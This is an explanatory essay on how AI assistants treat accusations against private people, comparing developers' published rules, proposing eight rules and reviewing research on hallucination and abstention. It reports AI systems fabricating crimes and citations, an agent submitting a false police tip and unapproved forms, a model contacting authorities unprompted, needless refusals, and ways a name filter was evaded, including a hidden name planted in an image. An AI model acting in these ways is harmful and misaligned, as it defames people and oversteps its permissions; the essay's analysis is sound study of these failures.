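OpenAI wanted models to acknowledge significant errors immediately and correct course. It also told them not to change a factual answer just to agree with the user, as Grok did when it dropped the real name of the Bondi rescuer. Both rules apply within a conversation, so neither helps a reader who has already closed the page. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the 2026 version of the Model Spec has a new section on human oversight, under which the model should make its errors and risks visible. That could help OpenAI's staff find a false accusation, but it gives the accused person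 no right to be told about it.

The rules on accuracy and on agreeing with users were defaults that a user could explicitly override. The rule on expressing uncertainty was weaker, since context alone could override it. A user who writes "just give me a name, no hedging" is therefore waiving a protection that mostly benefits someone else. The bookkeeper has no place in the chain of command, OpenAI's term for the priority a model gives to instructions from different sources.

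Users could not override the rule that models must operate within applicable law, which presumably includes defamation and data protection law. If local law made the model leave out something the Model Spec would otherwise allow, the model had to tell the user what type of information it had removed. Awkwardly, a note that it had removed criminal allegations about the bookkeeper would reveal to his neighbour that such allegations existed.

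### Claude's constitution and Grok's prompts

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution, and thinks the contrast has if anything widened. The version of the constitution published in January 2026 includes privacy and access to information among the many values Claude should weigh. Anthropic wants Claude to be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence", and to ask what a conscientious professional would do in its position. Such a professional is honest about mistakes and doesn't harm third parties on a client's behalf. When helping a journalist, Claude should also check facts as an exemplary journalist would. The constitution has no specific rule about private people accused of crimes.

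It does suggest a useful exercise, imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Of a thousand people who ask whether the bookkeeper attacked the market, most are curious or frightened, some may be his clients, and one may be thinking of going to his house. Saying that police have named nobody is a good answer for all of them, while adding his address would mainly help the last.

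xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025. One from that July told Grok to research current events by finding diverse sources that represent all parties, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It had no rule about private people. The warning about bias concerned opinions, so Grok should still have believed a newspaper's report of what police had announced. A model may not separate the two so neatly, though, and an hour after an attack the sources that look most diverse are social media posts, which may all repeat one guess. xAI revises its prompts often, and there is no public evidence on whether this wording contributed to Grok's errors about Michael Mallinson two months later.

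The last two rows of the table apply each text to the question "People online say [private name] is the attacker. Is it true?"

| | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 text | Claude's constitution, January 2026 | Grok prompt, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Withhold "private or sensitive information about people" | Weigh privacy against other values | No rule |
| Unproven accusations | No separate rule; damaging errors about people are a listed risk | No separate rule; avoid harming third parties | No rule |
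| Uncertainty about current events | Search, hedge or explain that no confident answer is possible | Be "calibrated and transparent" | Consult diverse sources; assume media opinions are biased |
| Correcting an earlier answer | Acknowledge a significant error immediately | Be honest about mistakes | No rule |
| What the text requires here | Look for better evidence, and don't agree just because the user seems to believe it | Give an honest account of how strong the evidence is, and consider the harm to the man | Search widely |
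| What it leaves to the model | Whether to repeat the rumour with a hedge | How much the harm to him should count | Nearly everything, including whether posts are evidence |

All three texts would permit a good answer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's also rule out a confident yes, because no reliable evidence supports one.

### Google's and Meta's definitions of harm

Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app are more relevant. They say the app should avoid inaccuracies that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, and one of their examples is incorrect news about ongoing violence. A false accusation against the bookkeeper on the morning of the attack probably qualifies, since it could put him in danger. A false story that he once stole from a shop might damage only his reputation, which the guidelines don't list. The guidelines are also for the Gemini app, whereas James Keene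 and the Munich publishers complained about AI Overviews.

Meta defines defamation in Llama Guard 3, a 2024 filter that other companies can run on a model's answers. The category covers statements that are "verifiably false" and likely to injure a living person's reputation. This definition is clear enough to test, but it suits settled facts much better than unfolding news. An hour after the attack, nobody may be able to verify that the bookkeeper was at his desk, so a filter that applied the definition literally would let the accusation through. A safer test would be whether anyone reliable has supported the accusation.

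### The case for principles and the case for rules

Anthropic's main argument for general principles is that rules can't anticipate every situation, so a model that follows one rigidly may do harm in a case nobody considered when writing it. Anthropic also worries that a rule that works against the user could teach a model, for example, that protecting itself matters more than helping. A rule never to discuss a named suspect would work against users by blocking a police appeal about an armed fugitive. It would also have stopped an assistant from telling people that Mallinson was innocent. Anthropic warns Claude against refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms, and OpenAI agrees at least that a model shouldn't avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive.

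OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework. According to the 2025 text, a model could in theory work out many defaults from higher principles, but spelling them out makes its behaviour more predictable. In a passage of the new version that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency, but that one which follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated.

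Anthropic concedes that rules make violations easier to identify and models harder to manipulate. Both advantages are large when an assistant must decide whether to name someone in unfolding news. A user who spends twenty messages insisting that broadcasters are hiding the attacker's name has more room to argue if the answer depends on the model's judgment than if a rule settles it. An outsider can also check whether an assistant named a private person before officials or a reliable outlet did, but would have trouble checking whether it acted with care.

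The case for a specific rule seems stronger when users ask the assistant to confirm an accusation. These requests recur after almost every attack, the harm is hard to undo, and with such a rule the assistant can still pass on everything police have announced. It would still need judgment to decide whether an outlet is reliable or whether someone is a private person.

Worked examples could help with those decisions if they were difficult enough. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An easy example would be a user who asks for a stranger's address in order to attack him. In a more instructive example, the bookkeeper's employer would ask about him after one local website reported that police had questioned and released him.

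### What would close the gap between rules and answers

OpenAI acknowledges that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as Cornelißen points out. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented OpenAI's own test suite in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. The bookkeeper could not learn much from an overall score, because a model could do well on most subjects and badly on questions about accused people.

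Publishing prompts isn't enough either. Nobody could have predicted from Grok's July prompt that Grok would credit a rumour to CNN, since nothing in the prompt told it to. A prompt only adds instructions to a trained model, and the tendency to invent sources probably comes from the training.

To let outsiders judge its conduct, a developer would need to publish its actual rule on accusations, including any internal detail. OpenAI notes that the public Model Spec may leave details out, and Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines in addition to the constitution. The developer would also need to keep dated copies of the instructions for each product, including search summaries and public bots, so that someone an assistant accused could find out which rules applied that day. It should report test results on accused people separately from the overall score and show how often the model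 refused questions it could have answered. After a serious error, the developer should explain what failed and what it changed. xAI did neither when reporters asked about Grok's answers on the Bondi attack.

A reasonable objection to publishing everything is that detailed rules help people get around them. If a rule allows an assistant to name someone once two outlets have done so, a hoaxer can set up two fake outlets. Whoever made the Crabtree site had already imitated a real one. A developer could keep its list of trusted sites private and still publish the rule and the test results.

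## A standard of conduct for answers about private people

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules leave it to the model whether to repeat an unproven accusation with a hedge. The cases are consistent enough to support a more definite standard. The table compares seven of them. In all seven, the accusations were false, and a simple precaution could have prevented or delayed the harm without anyone having to work out who was guilty.

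| Who was harmed | How the claim arose | What anyone could have found out at the time | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Mallinson, 2025 | Grok repeated a rumour and credited it to news outlets | Officials had named nobody, and the outlets had not reported it | Opening the reports before citing them |
| Arsen Ostrovsky, 2025 | Grok judged from a photograph that his wounds looked staged | He had appeared on television at the scene, wounded | Looking for reporting about him instead of judging the picture |
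| At least two men with the same name, 2026 | Grok apparently invented a face for a masked officer, and it spread with their name | The mask hid the officer's face | Declining to draw the face |
| Martin Bernklau, 2024 | Copilot confused a court reporter with the defendants he wrote about | He was the author of the articles | Requiring a sentence that connects him with the crime |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen, 2024 | ChatGPT invented a crime | Nobody had accused him of anything | Answering that it had no reliable information about him |
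| James Keene, 2025 | An AI Overview probably confused him with a man he had informed on | The linked page did not contain the claim about a life sentence | Comparing the draft with the page |
| Richard Jewell, 1996 | A newspaper reported that the FBI suspected him | Nobody had charged him | Leaving out his name and role that day |

No single precaution covers all seven cases. Opening the cited page would have exposed the errors about Mallinson and Keene, but Bernklau's name was on the pages about the crimes, and no page could have shown what the masked officer looked like. The table makes prevention look easier than it is because it lacks cases in which the truth stayed unclear. A case usually reaches a reporter or a court only after somebody has shown that the claim was wrong.

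Refusing to discuss named people would have prevented most of the assistants' errors, but it would also have withheld a lot of accurate news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, lists refusing a legitimate news question as a failure, along with inventing facts and citing sources that don't support a claim. A standard for accusations has to prevent both errors and unnecessary refusals.

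### Eight rules

The following rules are a synthesis of the cases and codes, and each is stated with its basis. No court, newsroom or developer has adopted them as a set.

1. Do not introduce a private person's name into an accusation. If a user asks who carried out an attack and only social media posts supply a name, the assistant should leave it out, along with any job, street or age that would identify the person. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court reasoned that private people never chose the risk of public attack, and the Society of Professional Journalists advises reporters to consider the consequences of naming a suspect before charges. The rule doesn't cover a police appeal about a dangerous fugitive, or an official announcement that someone faces a serious charge.

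2. Do not endorse a damaging claim unless an official or independently reported source makes it. The assistant must find the sentence that supports the claim and check that it concerns the same person. The rule rests on the Munich ruling and on Grok's false citations in the Mallinson case. Sources are often less independent than they look. Yezza and colleagues describe Perplexity crediting a Belgian broadcaster with articles that came almost entirely from news agencies, and Gemini citing another Gemini conversation. Two websites that carry the same agency report count as one source, and another assistant's answer doesn't count at all.

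3. Attribute what people have said, and date it. The *New York Post*'s front page about Boston shows why the date matters, since police had already cleared the two spectators. An assistant can get this wrong even with the right page open. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope, although he had died and the page it cited named his successor. The attribution should also be no stronger than it was in the source, so "may have planted" must not become "planted".

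4. Keep "questioned", "detained", "charged" and "convicted" apart, and say what the charge is. English privacy law treats a charge as a turning point. After Charlie Kirk's murder, police detained a man, released him and charged him with obstruction, according to PolitiFact. To write that police "charged a man after the shooting" would be true, and most readers would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

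5. Do not identify suspects from faces. The Minneapolis shooting is the clearest case. Experts warn that AI cannot "unmask" anyone, as MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) explains, and one man whom users connected with the invented face told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota. The rule should cover victims too. Social media users also shared a photograph of another woman as a picture of Renee Good, who died in the shooting, and PolitiFact found one such post with over 600,000 views. An assistant can still describe what a photograph shows.

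6. Leave out addresses and relatives. The rule rests on Britain's Editors' Code and on what happened to Bernklau, whose address Copilot gave out, and to Mallinson's daughter, who received hateful messages. Assistants should also respect a name that newsrooms are deliberately withholding. ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian criminal trial whom the country's news outlets had generally not named because of the victim's age.

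7. Say clearly when a rumour is known to be false. Once Mallinson had told the Times that he was in Toronto, "unverified" was needlessly weak. But an assistant needs evidence before it calls a claim false, and a lack of coverage is not enough. Asked about a disputed event, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, the event had not happened.

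8. Correct earlier answers in the same conversation. Journalists' codes and the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec support this rule. An assistant shouldn't depend on users to notice its errors, as Grok largely did after the Bondi Beach attack. If a later search contradicts something it has said, its next answer should begin by saying what was wrong.

Only the rules on naming people and sharing personal details depend much on whether someone is a private person. The rules on using accurate sources and choosing the right word for what police have done also apply to public figures, such as senators.

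### One rumour at four moments

The street market example can show how the rules work together as the facts change. At each stage, a neighbour gives an assistant the bookkeeper's full name and asks whether he was the attacker.

One hour after the attack, police have not said whom they arrested, and the only grounds for suspecting the bookkeeper are three posts and his white van.

| Kind of answer | What the assistant writes |
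|---|---|
| Good | "I can find no official statement or news report that connects him with the attack. As of 10:15 this morning, police had confirmed two deaths and one arrest, and had not said whom they arrested. If you saw something yourself, please tell the police." |
| Needless refusal | "I can't discuss whether a private individual was involved in a crime. Please follow official sources for updates." |
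| Reckless | "Yes, multiple reports identify him as the attacker. He drives a white van like the one in the video, and police have made an arrest." |

The refusal protects the bookkeeper less than it seems to, because his neighbour asked about him directly and may take the refusal as a sign that there is something to hide. It also withholds the news of the arrest from her.

The reckless answer includes two true details, the van and the arrest, but no reliable source has connected either one to both the attack and the bookkeeper. The "multiple reports" it cites are the three posts. A more cautious version might say, "Social media users have named him, but police have not confirmed it." That is accurate but still harmful, because the user may never have seen the posts, and "have not confirmed" suggests that police probably will. The good answer doesn't mention the posts. If she had quoted them,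 the answer should have said that they offered no evidence.

Four hours after the attack, the bookkeeper has told a local television reporter that he was at his desk all morning. A good answer would now be:

> "I can find no evidence that he was. He told a local television reporter at 1 p.m. that he had been at work all morning. Police have not named the person they arrested, and as of 1:30 p.m. they were still holding that person."

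A guilty man might also deny the rumour, so the assistant doesn't yet call it false. But the last sentence helps the neighbour, because a man who is giving interviews can't be the person in the cell. The bookkeeper remains a private person after his denial, so the assistant still shouldn't mention him to someone who asks only who attacked the market.

By the next day, police have named another man and charged him with both murders. They have also announced that he acted alone.

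> "No, that rumour was false. Police have charged another man with both murders and say he acted alone. He has not yet stood trial. When you asked yesterday, police had not named anyone."

The announcement that he acted alone matters, because charging one person doesn't by itself clear another. The neighbour asked about the bookkeeper, so the answer doesn't need the other man's name. If she then asks who he is, the assistant can give the name and say that police announced it. If it had given her the reckless answer on Saturday, it should begin by correcting it: "I was wrong yesterday to say that reports identified him as the attacker. No reliable report did."

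A year later, a jury convicts the man whom police charged.

> "No, he had nothing to do with it, and the rumour about him was false. A jury convicted another man of both murders last month."

By now the person asking is more likely to be a new client who half remembers the rumour. If a client asks only whether the bookkeeper is qualified, the assistant should answer without mentioning the rumour.

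An acquittal would have been harder to handle. If the jury had acquitted the defendant, some people would have started looking for another culprit, and the old posts would have been easy to find. In that case, the assistant should report the verdict and repeat that no reliable evidence ever connected the bookkeeper with the attack. The acquitted man needs protection too, so an answer about him should begin with the acquittal, not the charge.

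### When officials are wrong or protecting themselves

A standard that relies on official sources will sometimes spread their mistakes, and the risk is greatest when officials are themselves under suspicion. After an ICE officer killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, federal, state and local officials gave conflicting accounts of the shooting, according to PolitiFact. The *Minnesota Star Tribune* then identified the officer. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* reports that the Department of Homeland Security would not confirm the name and told the newspaper to delete its story immediately. If assistants relied only on official statements, a department could keep an officer's name out of their answers by declining to confirm it.

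This is why the rules give independent reporting equal weight. An assistant could have given the officer's name, cited the newspaper and added that the department refused to confirm it. An officer who kills someone on duty has a much weaker claim to privacy about that act than a bystander does, but the assistant should still leave out his address and relatives. It should also attribute the official account rather than state it as fact. If officials disagree or a video contradicts them, the assistant should mention this in the same answer, because a reader who sees only "police say" may reasonably assume that nobody disputes the account.

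The standard doesn't solve the whole problem, because in the first hours after a police killing, the police may be the only source that meets it. They may say the dead person was armed, and that person can't reply. A bystander who saw otherwise has no official status and may not yet have spoken to a reporter. The rules should therefore allow an assistant to report, with attribution, a named witness's public account of what officials did, as long as the assistant doesn't identify a particular officer based on that account alone. Even so, the police account will usually reach more people first. Attribution also won't fully protect the dead person's reputation, since it did little to protect Jewell's.

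### People who accuse the powerful

Someone who accuses a powerful person of abuse often has no official finding to support the claim, and may struggle to get a newspaper to publish it. An assistant that ignored every accusation until a court had ruled would mostly help people who can afford to delay the ruling.

A government minister or the head of a film studio is not a private person, so if a woman publicly accuses one of them under her own name, the assistant can report that she did, say where, and include the accused person's reply. It doesn't have to decide who is telling the truth. It can also help her before anyone has reported her account, for example by organising her records, drafting a complaint or finding a lawyer. She is then making the claim herself, and the people who receive it can question her.

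The accuser may also be a private person, and calling her a liar would be a damaging claim about her. When the assistant finds no independent support for what she says, it should say only that it found none.

The rules work less well when both people are private. Suppose a tenant says that her landlord let himself into her flat at night. An assistant can help her write to the police or the council, but it won't repeat her account when the next tenant asks about the same landlord. If her account is true, the next tenant misses a warning that a neighbour might have given. American law sometimes protects such warnings, partly because of the relationship between the person giving the warning and the person receiving it. An assistant has no comparable relationship with either tenant, and it usually cannot tell whether the first is honest.

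People whom reporters tend to ignore will also wait longer for their accusations to meet these rules. An accusation in a town without a newspaper may never meet the requirement for independent reporting, even if it's true. An assistant can tell the accuser which regulators, charities or reporters take up such cases, but it can't make them investigate.

### Whether silence helps a rumour

When an assistant refuses to discuss a rumour, it sends anyone who was trying to check it back to the posts where they saw it, and people who hear nothing but the rumour may go on believing it. Assistants sometimes refuse too much. Copilot told an evaluator from the broadcaster NRK that one of Norway's biggest news stories, about a doctor accused of abusing patients, was "off-limits", although NRK had covered it intensively.

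Under the rules, an assistant always answers a question about a rumour but doesn't bring up a rumour the user hasn't mentioned. This doesn't help a reader who has already seen the bookkeeper's name and asks only who attacked the market. She gets an accurate answer that doesn't mention him, and may keep believing the posts. The assistant could add, "Names are circulating online, and police have not confirmed any of them." Early on, that would warn her without telling anyone else whom to suspect. A direct denial would persuade her more, but it would introduce the bookkeeper's name to everyone who had never heard it.

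A bot that replies in public has to be more careful, because thousands of people may read its answer to one person. If someone posts the bookkeeper's name and asks whether the accusation is true, the bot can reply that police have not named anyone and that no reliable report supports the post. It doesn't need to repeat his name. Doing so would make the reply easier to find in a search for him and easier to quote out of context.

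### When it is unclear who is private

Reasonable people could disagree about whether someone like Ostrovsky, a lawyer who gave an interview while wounded, is a private person, and any test of assistants has to allow for this disagreement.

When an assistant is unsure whether someone is a public figure, it should treat them as private, because a mistake in that direction usually does less harm. Readers may have to wait until a reliable outlet reports an accusation against a public figure, but the opposite mistake may help attach a false accusation to a private person for years.

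A delay of even a few hours matters a great deal if the accusation concerns a candidate on the eve of an election. An assistant can also miss local power if it judges status by the number of search results. A headteacher or a landlord who owns half a street may have no more pages online than the bookkeeper, so the assistant would protect them too much. It should look at what the person does and whether the accusation concerns that role. A report that a headteacher ignored complaints about a member of staff concerns her job, even if nobody outside the town has heard of her, though the report still needs a reliable source.

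### Agents that post, file forms and report people

An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks, such as publishing a post or filling in a form, as well as answering questions. It can send a false accusation to the police or an employer before anyone has read it, whereas a false accusation from a chatbot can't go any further until someone reads it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while Anthropic was testing the model on randomly selected web pages. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and buying things, but not submitting forms. The tip named nobody and the website marked it as spam, but police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

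Anderson (2026), in *After Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip*, describes another incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submitting them. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judges that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. That fairly describes the outcomes, but a form naming a real person could send officers to that person's door.

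The eight rules apply to whatever an agent writes, but an agent can also act, so it needs further precautions. An agent should never put an invented statement about a real event or person into a live form, even as sample text. If a submission accuses an identifiable person, a person should read and approve the exact wording before the agent sends it. The agent should also disclose in the submission that an AI system prepared it, and include a human contact whom the recipient can ask about the basis for the accusation. Developers would do better to list the forms an agent may submit than the actions it must avoid, because they will always forget some of those actions.

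In a chat, an assistant can correct itself in its next answer, but an agent that has sent a false report must tell everyone who received it. The agent therefore needs a record of what it sent and to whom, and somebody has to check that record within hours.

There is more dispute about whether an agent should report suspected crimes on its own initiative. VentureBeat described a backlash against Anthropic over an earlier model, Claude 4 Opus, which would contact the authorities or the press in some circumstances if it concluded that a user was doing something seriously wrong. An essay published by O'Reilly argues that mistaken reports would endanger people.

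Even a very accurate agent would accuse many innocent people if serious crime is rare among its users. Suppose an agent monitors a million users, of whom 100 are committing a serious crime, and it detects 99 percent of the guilty and wrongly suspects one in a thousand of the others. It would report 99 guilty people and about 1,000 innocent ones, so roughly ten of every eleven reports would be false.

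The counterargument is that an agent reviewing a company's accounts may find a real fraud that no employee has noticed. It can take the evidence to someone the company has chosen to receive such concerns, who can then decide whether to call the police. This gives an innocent employee a chance to explain a strange payment before being accused. But if the person who receives the report is committing the fraud, they may not pass it on.

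## Training a model to hold back and still answer

The crudest way to stop an assistant from accusing someone is to stop it from mentioning them at all. In late November 2024, users noticed that whenever the name David Mayer came up, ChatGPT replied that it was unable to produce a response and ended the chat. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

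ChatGPT had defamed at least two of these people. It falsely described Hood as a criminal in a bribery case that he had exposed as a whistleblower. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, which may be when it first blocked a name. ChatGPT also falsely accused Turley of misconduct and cited a nonexistent *Washington Post* article. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, objected that the company had responded to its own error by making him disappear.

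Blocking names stopped ChatGPT from repeating the falsehoods, but it also stopped any other answer that included a blocked name. Hundreds of people may be called David Mayer, and a teacher with one in her class couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. One David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, had already spent his last years dealing with the consequences of a militant using his name as an alias, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* OpenAI would not say whether the block had anything to do with him. ChatGPT also couldn't relay news about a blocked person, very likely including Ars Technica's article about the blocks.

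The filter was hard to get around inside ChatGPT. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that even asking it to read the name backwards produced an error. But the block didn't apply to OpenAI's developer interface, so another company's chatbot built on the same model could still use the names. People could also use the filter against other users. Riley Goodside, an engineer, hid the name in faint type in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website owner might have hidden a name in a page to keep ChatGPT away from it.

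Above all, the filter only acted on text the model had already written and left the model itself unchanged, so blocking Hood's name did not stop it from falsely accusing someone else of a crime. A private person would have had to learn of the accusation and complain before getting even this protection.

OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" within days and explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The Independent found that the other five names remained blocked. In April 2025 MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, still got the error when it asked who Turley was. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* now describes a case-by-case process. People send links to the chats, proof of identity and evidence, and OpenAI weighs factors such as their role in public life, whether the information is accurate and how relevant any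 allegation still is. Weighing these factors is better than blocking a name outright, though OpenAI says it can't independently investigate disputed facts. The help page does not mention blocking whole names, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still does it.

### Facts that appear only once

A lasting fix has to change how the model responds to a name it knows little about. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why models invent facts. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

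The paper begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. If the model were given plausible sentences, half of them true and half false, the probability it assigns to each could be used to sort the true from the false. A model that wrote only true sentences would be good at this sorting. A model that sorts badly must therefore write some falsehoods, and the paper proves that its rate of false output is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting errors. Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

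The paper uses an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model is missing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, then the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. By similar reasoning, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training data is true. This assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur, which pretraining encourages.

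This argument implies that private people are worst off, because each fact about someone like the bookkeeper in the street market example may appear in the training data only once or not at all.

The risk of a false answer also depends on how the question is worded. The birthday result depends on there being many possible wrong answers, so it implies very little about yes-or-no questions. A model asked whether the bookkeeper has a criminal conviction could do well just by having learned that most people don't. "What was he convicted of?" is much more dangerous, because hundreds of crimes would be plausible answers and the only correct reply is to reject the premise.

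*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic proof. It shows that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of an invented answer arbitrarily close to zero. There may be enough data about a senator, but there isn't enough about the bookkeeper, or about anyone's part in an attack that happened an hour ago. The two results are compatible, and Kalai and colleagues don't think invented answers are inevitable either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

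### Tests that reward a guess

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this effort. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave it partial credit at most. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess. Searching the web reduces errors, but the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing reliable.

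"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes including a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 70 percent sure should then say "I don't know", because answering would earn 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 points on average. At 95 percent it should answer, because the average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5.

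| Chance of being right | Average score at *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | At *t* = 0.9 (penalty 9) | At *t* = 0.99 (penalty 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.4 | −2.0 | −29.0 |
| 95% | +0.9 | +0.5 | −4.0 |
| 99.5% | +0.99 | +0.95 | +0.5 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, adds an experiment with four models that are now about a year old. The researchers asked each model 4,326 short factual questions. They then tried a simple precaution in which the model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The figures below are per 100 questions and are derived from the published scores.

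| Model | Right / wrong / no answer | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The precaution removed between 10 and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with between 3 and 13 right ones. That tradeoff is well worth making for accusations of murder, but it would have lowered every model's score on an ordinary accuracy test.

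The researchers repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so each would have done better by never answering.

Stating the rule could also reduce needless abstention. When the instructions neither rewarded abstaining nor penalized mistakes, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 46 percent of the questions correctly instead of 37 percent, so it had been withholding a fair number of correct answers. The experiment tested instructions, not training, but it is evidence that one model can be cautious about some questions and forthcoming about others.

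### A higher threshold for accusations

A developer could set *t* according to the harm a mistake would do, including to the person accused. A threshold of 0.5 might suit a question about when the street market opens, while 0.99 might suit a claim that a named private person attacked the market.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that anyone can set penalties by real-world harm in general, since the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. They prefer stated thresholds, even arbitrary ones. Their doubt is fair for human knowledge as a whole, but accusations of crime against private people are a narrow category, and people can easily agree that mistakes about them are very harmful. The harder problem is that real users don't attach a scoring rule to their questions, so the model would have to detect, without being told, that it is about to accuse someone. No published experiment seems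 to have trained a model with a separate threshold for accusations.

An assistant can still report the news under a high confidence threshold, because one that can read the police statement can be more than 99 percent sure of what police have announced. If police have named nobody, a test should score a reply that says so as a correct answer, not an abstention. Otherwise the model will learn that declining to answer is just as good.

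The rule depends on how accurately the model estimates its own confidence, and a model that treats copied rumours as independent evidence will be sincere but far too confident. Suppose the attacker is one of about 10,000 men in the town, and a post naming the bookkeeper is three times as likely to appear if he is guilty as if he is innocent. One post raises the odds of his guilt from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Ten independent posts would triple the odds ten times, making his guilt about 86 percent likely. But if nine people copied the first post, the ten posts are worth no more than one, and the chance that he is guilty is still about 0.03 percent.

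Having the model answer twice wouldn't expose this mistake, because two answers written from the same rumour will agree. Comparing answers works for details a model invents from memory, since those tend to vary. When Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. For unfolding news, then, the threshold has to depend on the claim's source as well as the model's confidence.

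### Whether a model recognises a name

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something like a sense of familiarity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they describe in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable idea. One group of features is active by default when a user asks a question and leads the model to reply that it can't answer. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this default. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they artificially switched on the features for known names, the model confidently named a sport for Batkin too.

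Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues reached a similar result with Google's smaller Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025). They found internal directions that separated familiar from unfamiliar athletes, films, songs and cities. Strengthening the direction for unfamiliar names made a model refuse questions about famous names. Strengthening the direction for familiar names made it invent facts about names it didn't know.

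These experiments changed the models' activity directly, so they are good evidence that the signal helps cause an answer. A developer could in principle read the signal before the model replies, and require it to retrieve sources or abstain when a name is unfamiliar.

But recognising a name is different from knowing a particular fact about the person. When Anthropic's researchers asked for a paper by a well-known AI scientist, the model recognised him and named a paper he hadn't written. Similarly, the court reporter Martin Bernklau's name may have been familiar enough to keep a model from saying "I don't know", even though it had little reliable information about him. The experiments also concerned the model's memory. After an attack, retrieved text may repeat a stranger's name throughout the conversation, and it's unclear whether the signal would still mark him as unfamiliar.

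### What training and checking have achieved

Several groups have trained models to abstain instead of only instructing them to. Wei and colleagues, in *TruthRL* (2025), used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training reinforces those that score well. They gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the scoring rule above with *t* = 0.5. Across four benchmarks, this reduced invented answers by 28.9 percent compared with ordinary training that rewarded only correctness. It also improved a combined measure of truthfulness, which gives abstention more credit than error, by 21.1 percent. The gains appeared with and without retrieval.

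In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained models to state their confidence with each answer, and scored both the confidence and the answer. The stated confidence became much more accurate, and the answers were no less accurate than before. But an assistant that told users there was a 4 percent chance the bookkeeper was guilty would still be spreading the suspicion, even if that number were accurate. The developer should use the number to decide what the assistant writes, and leave it out of the reply.

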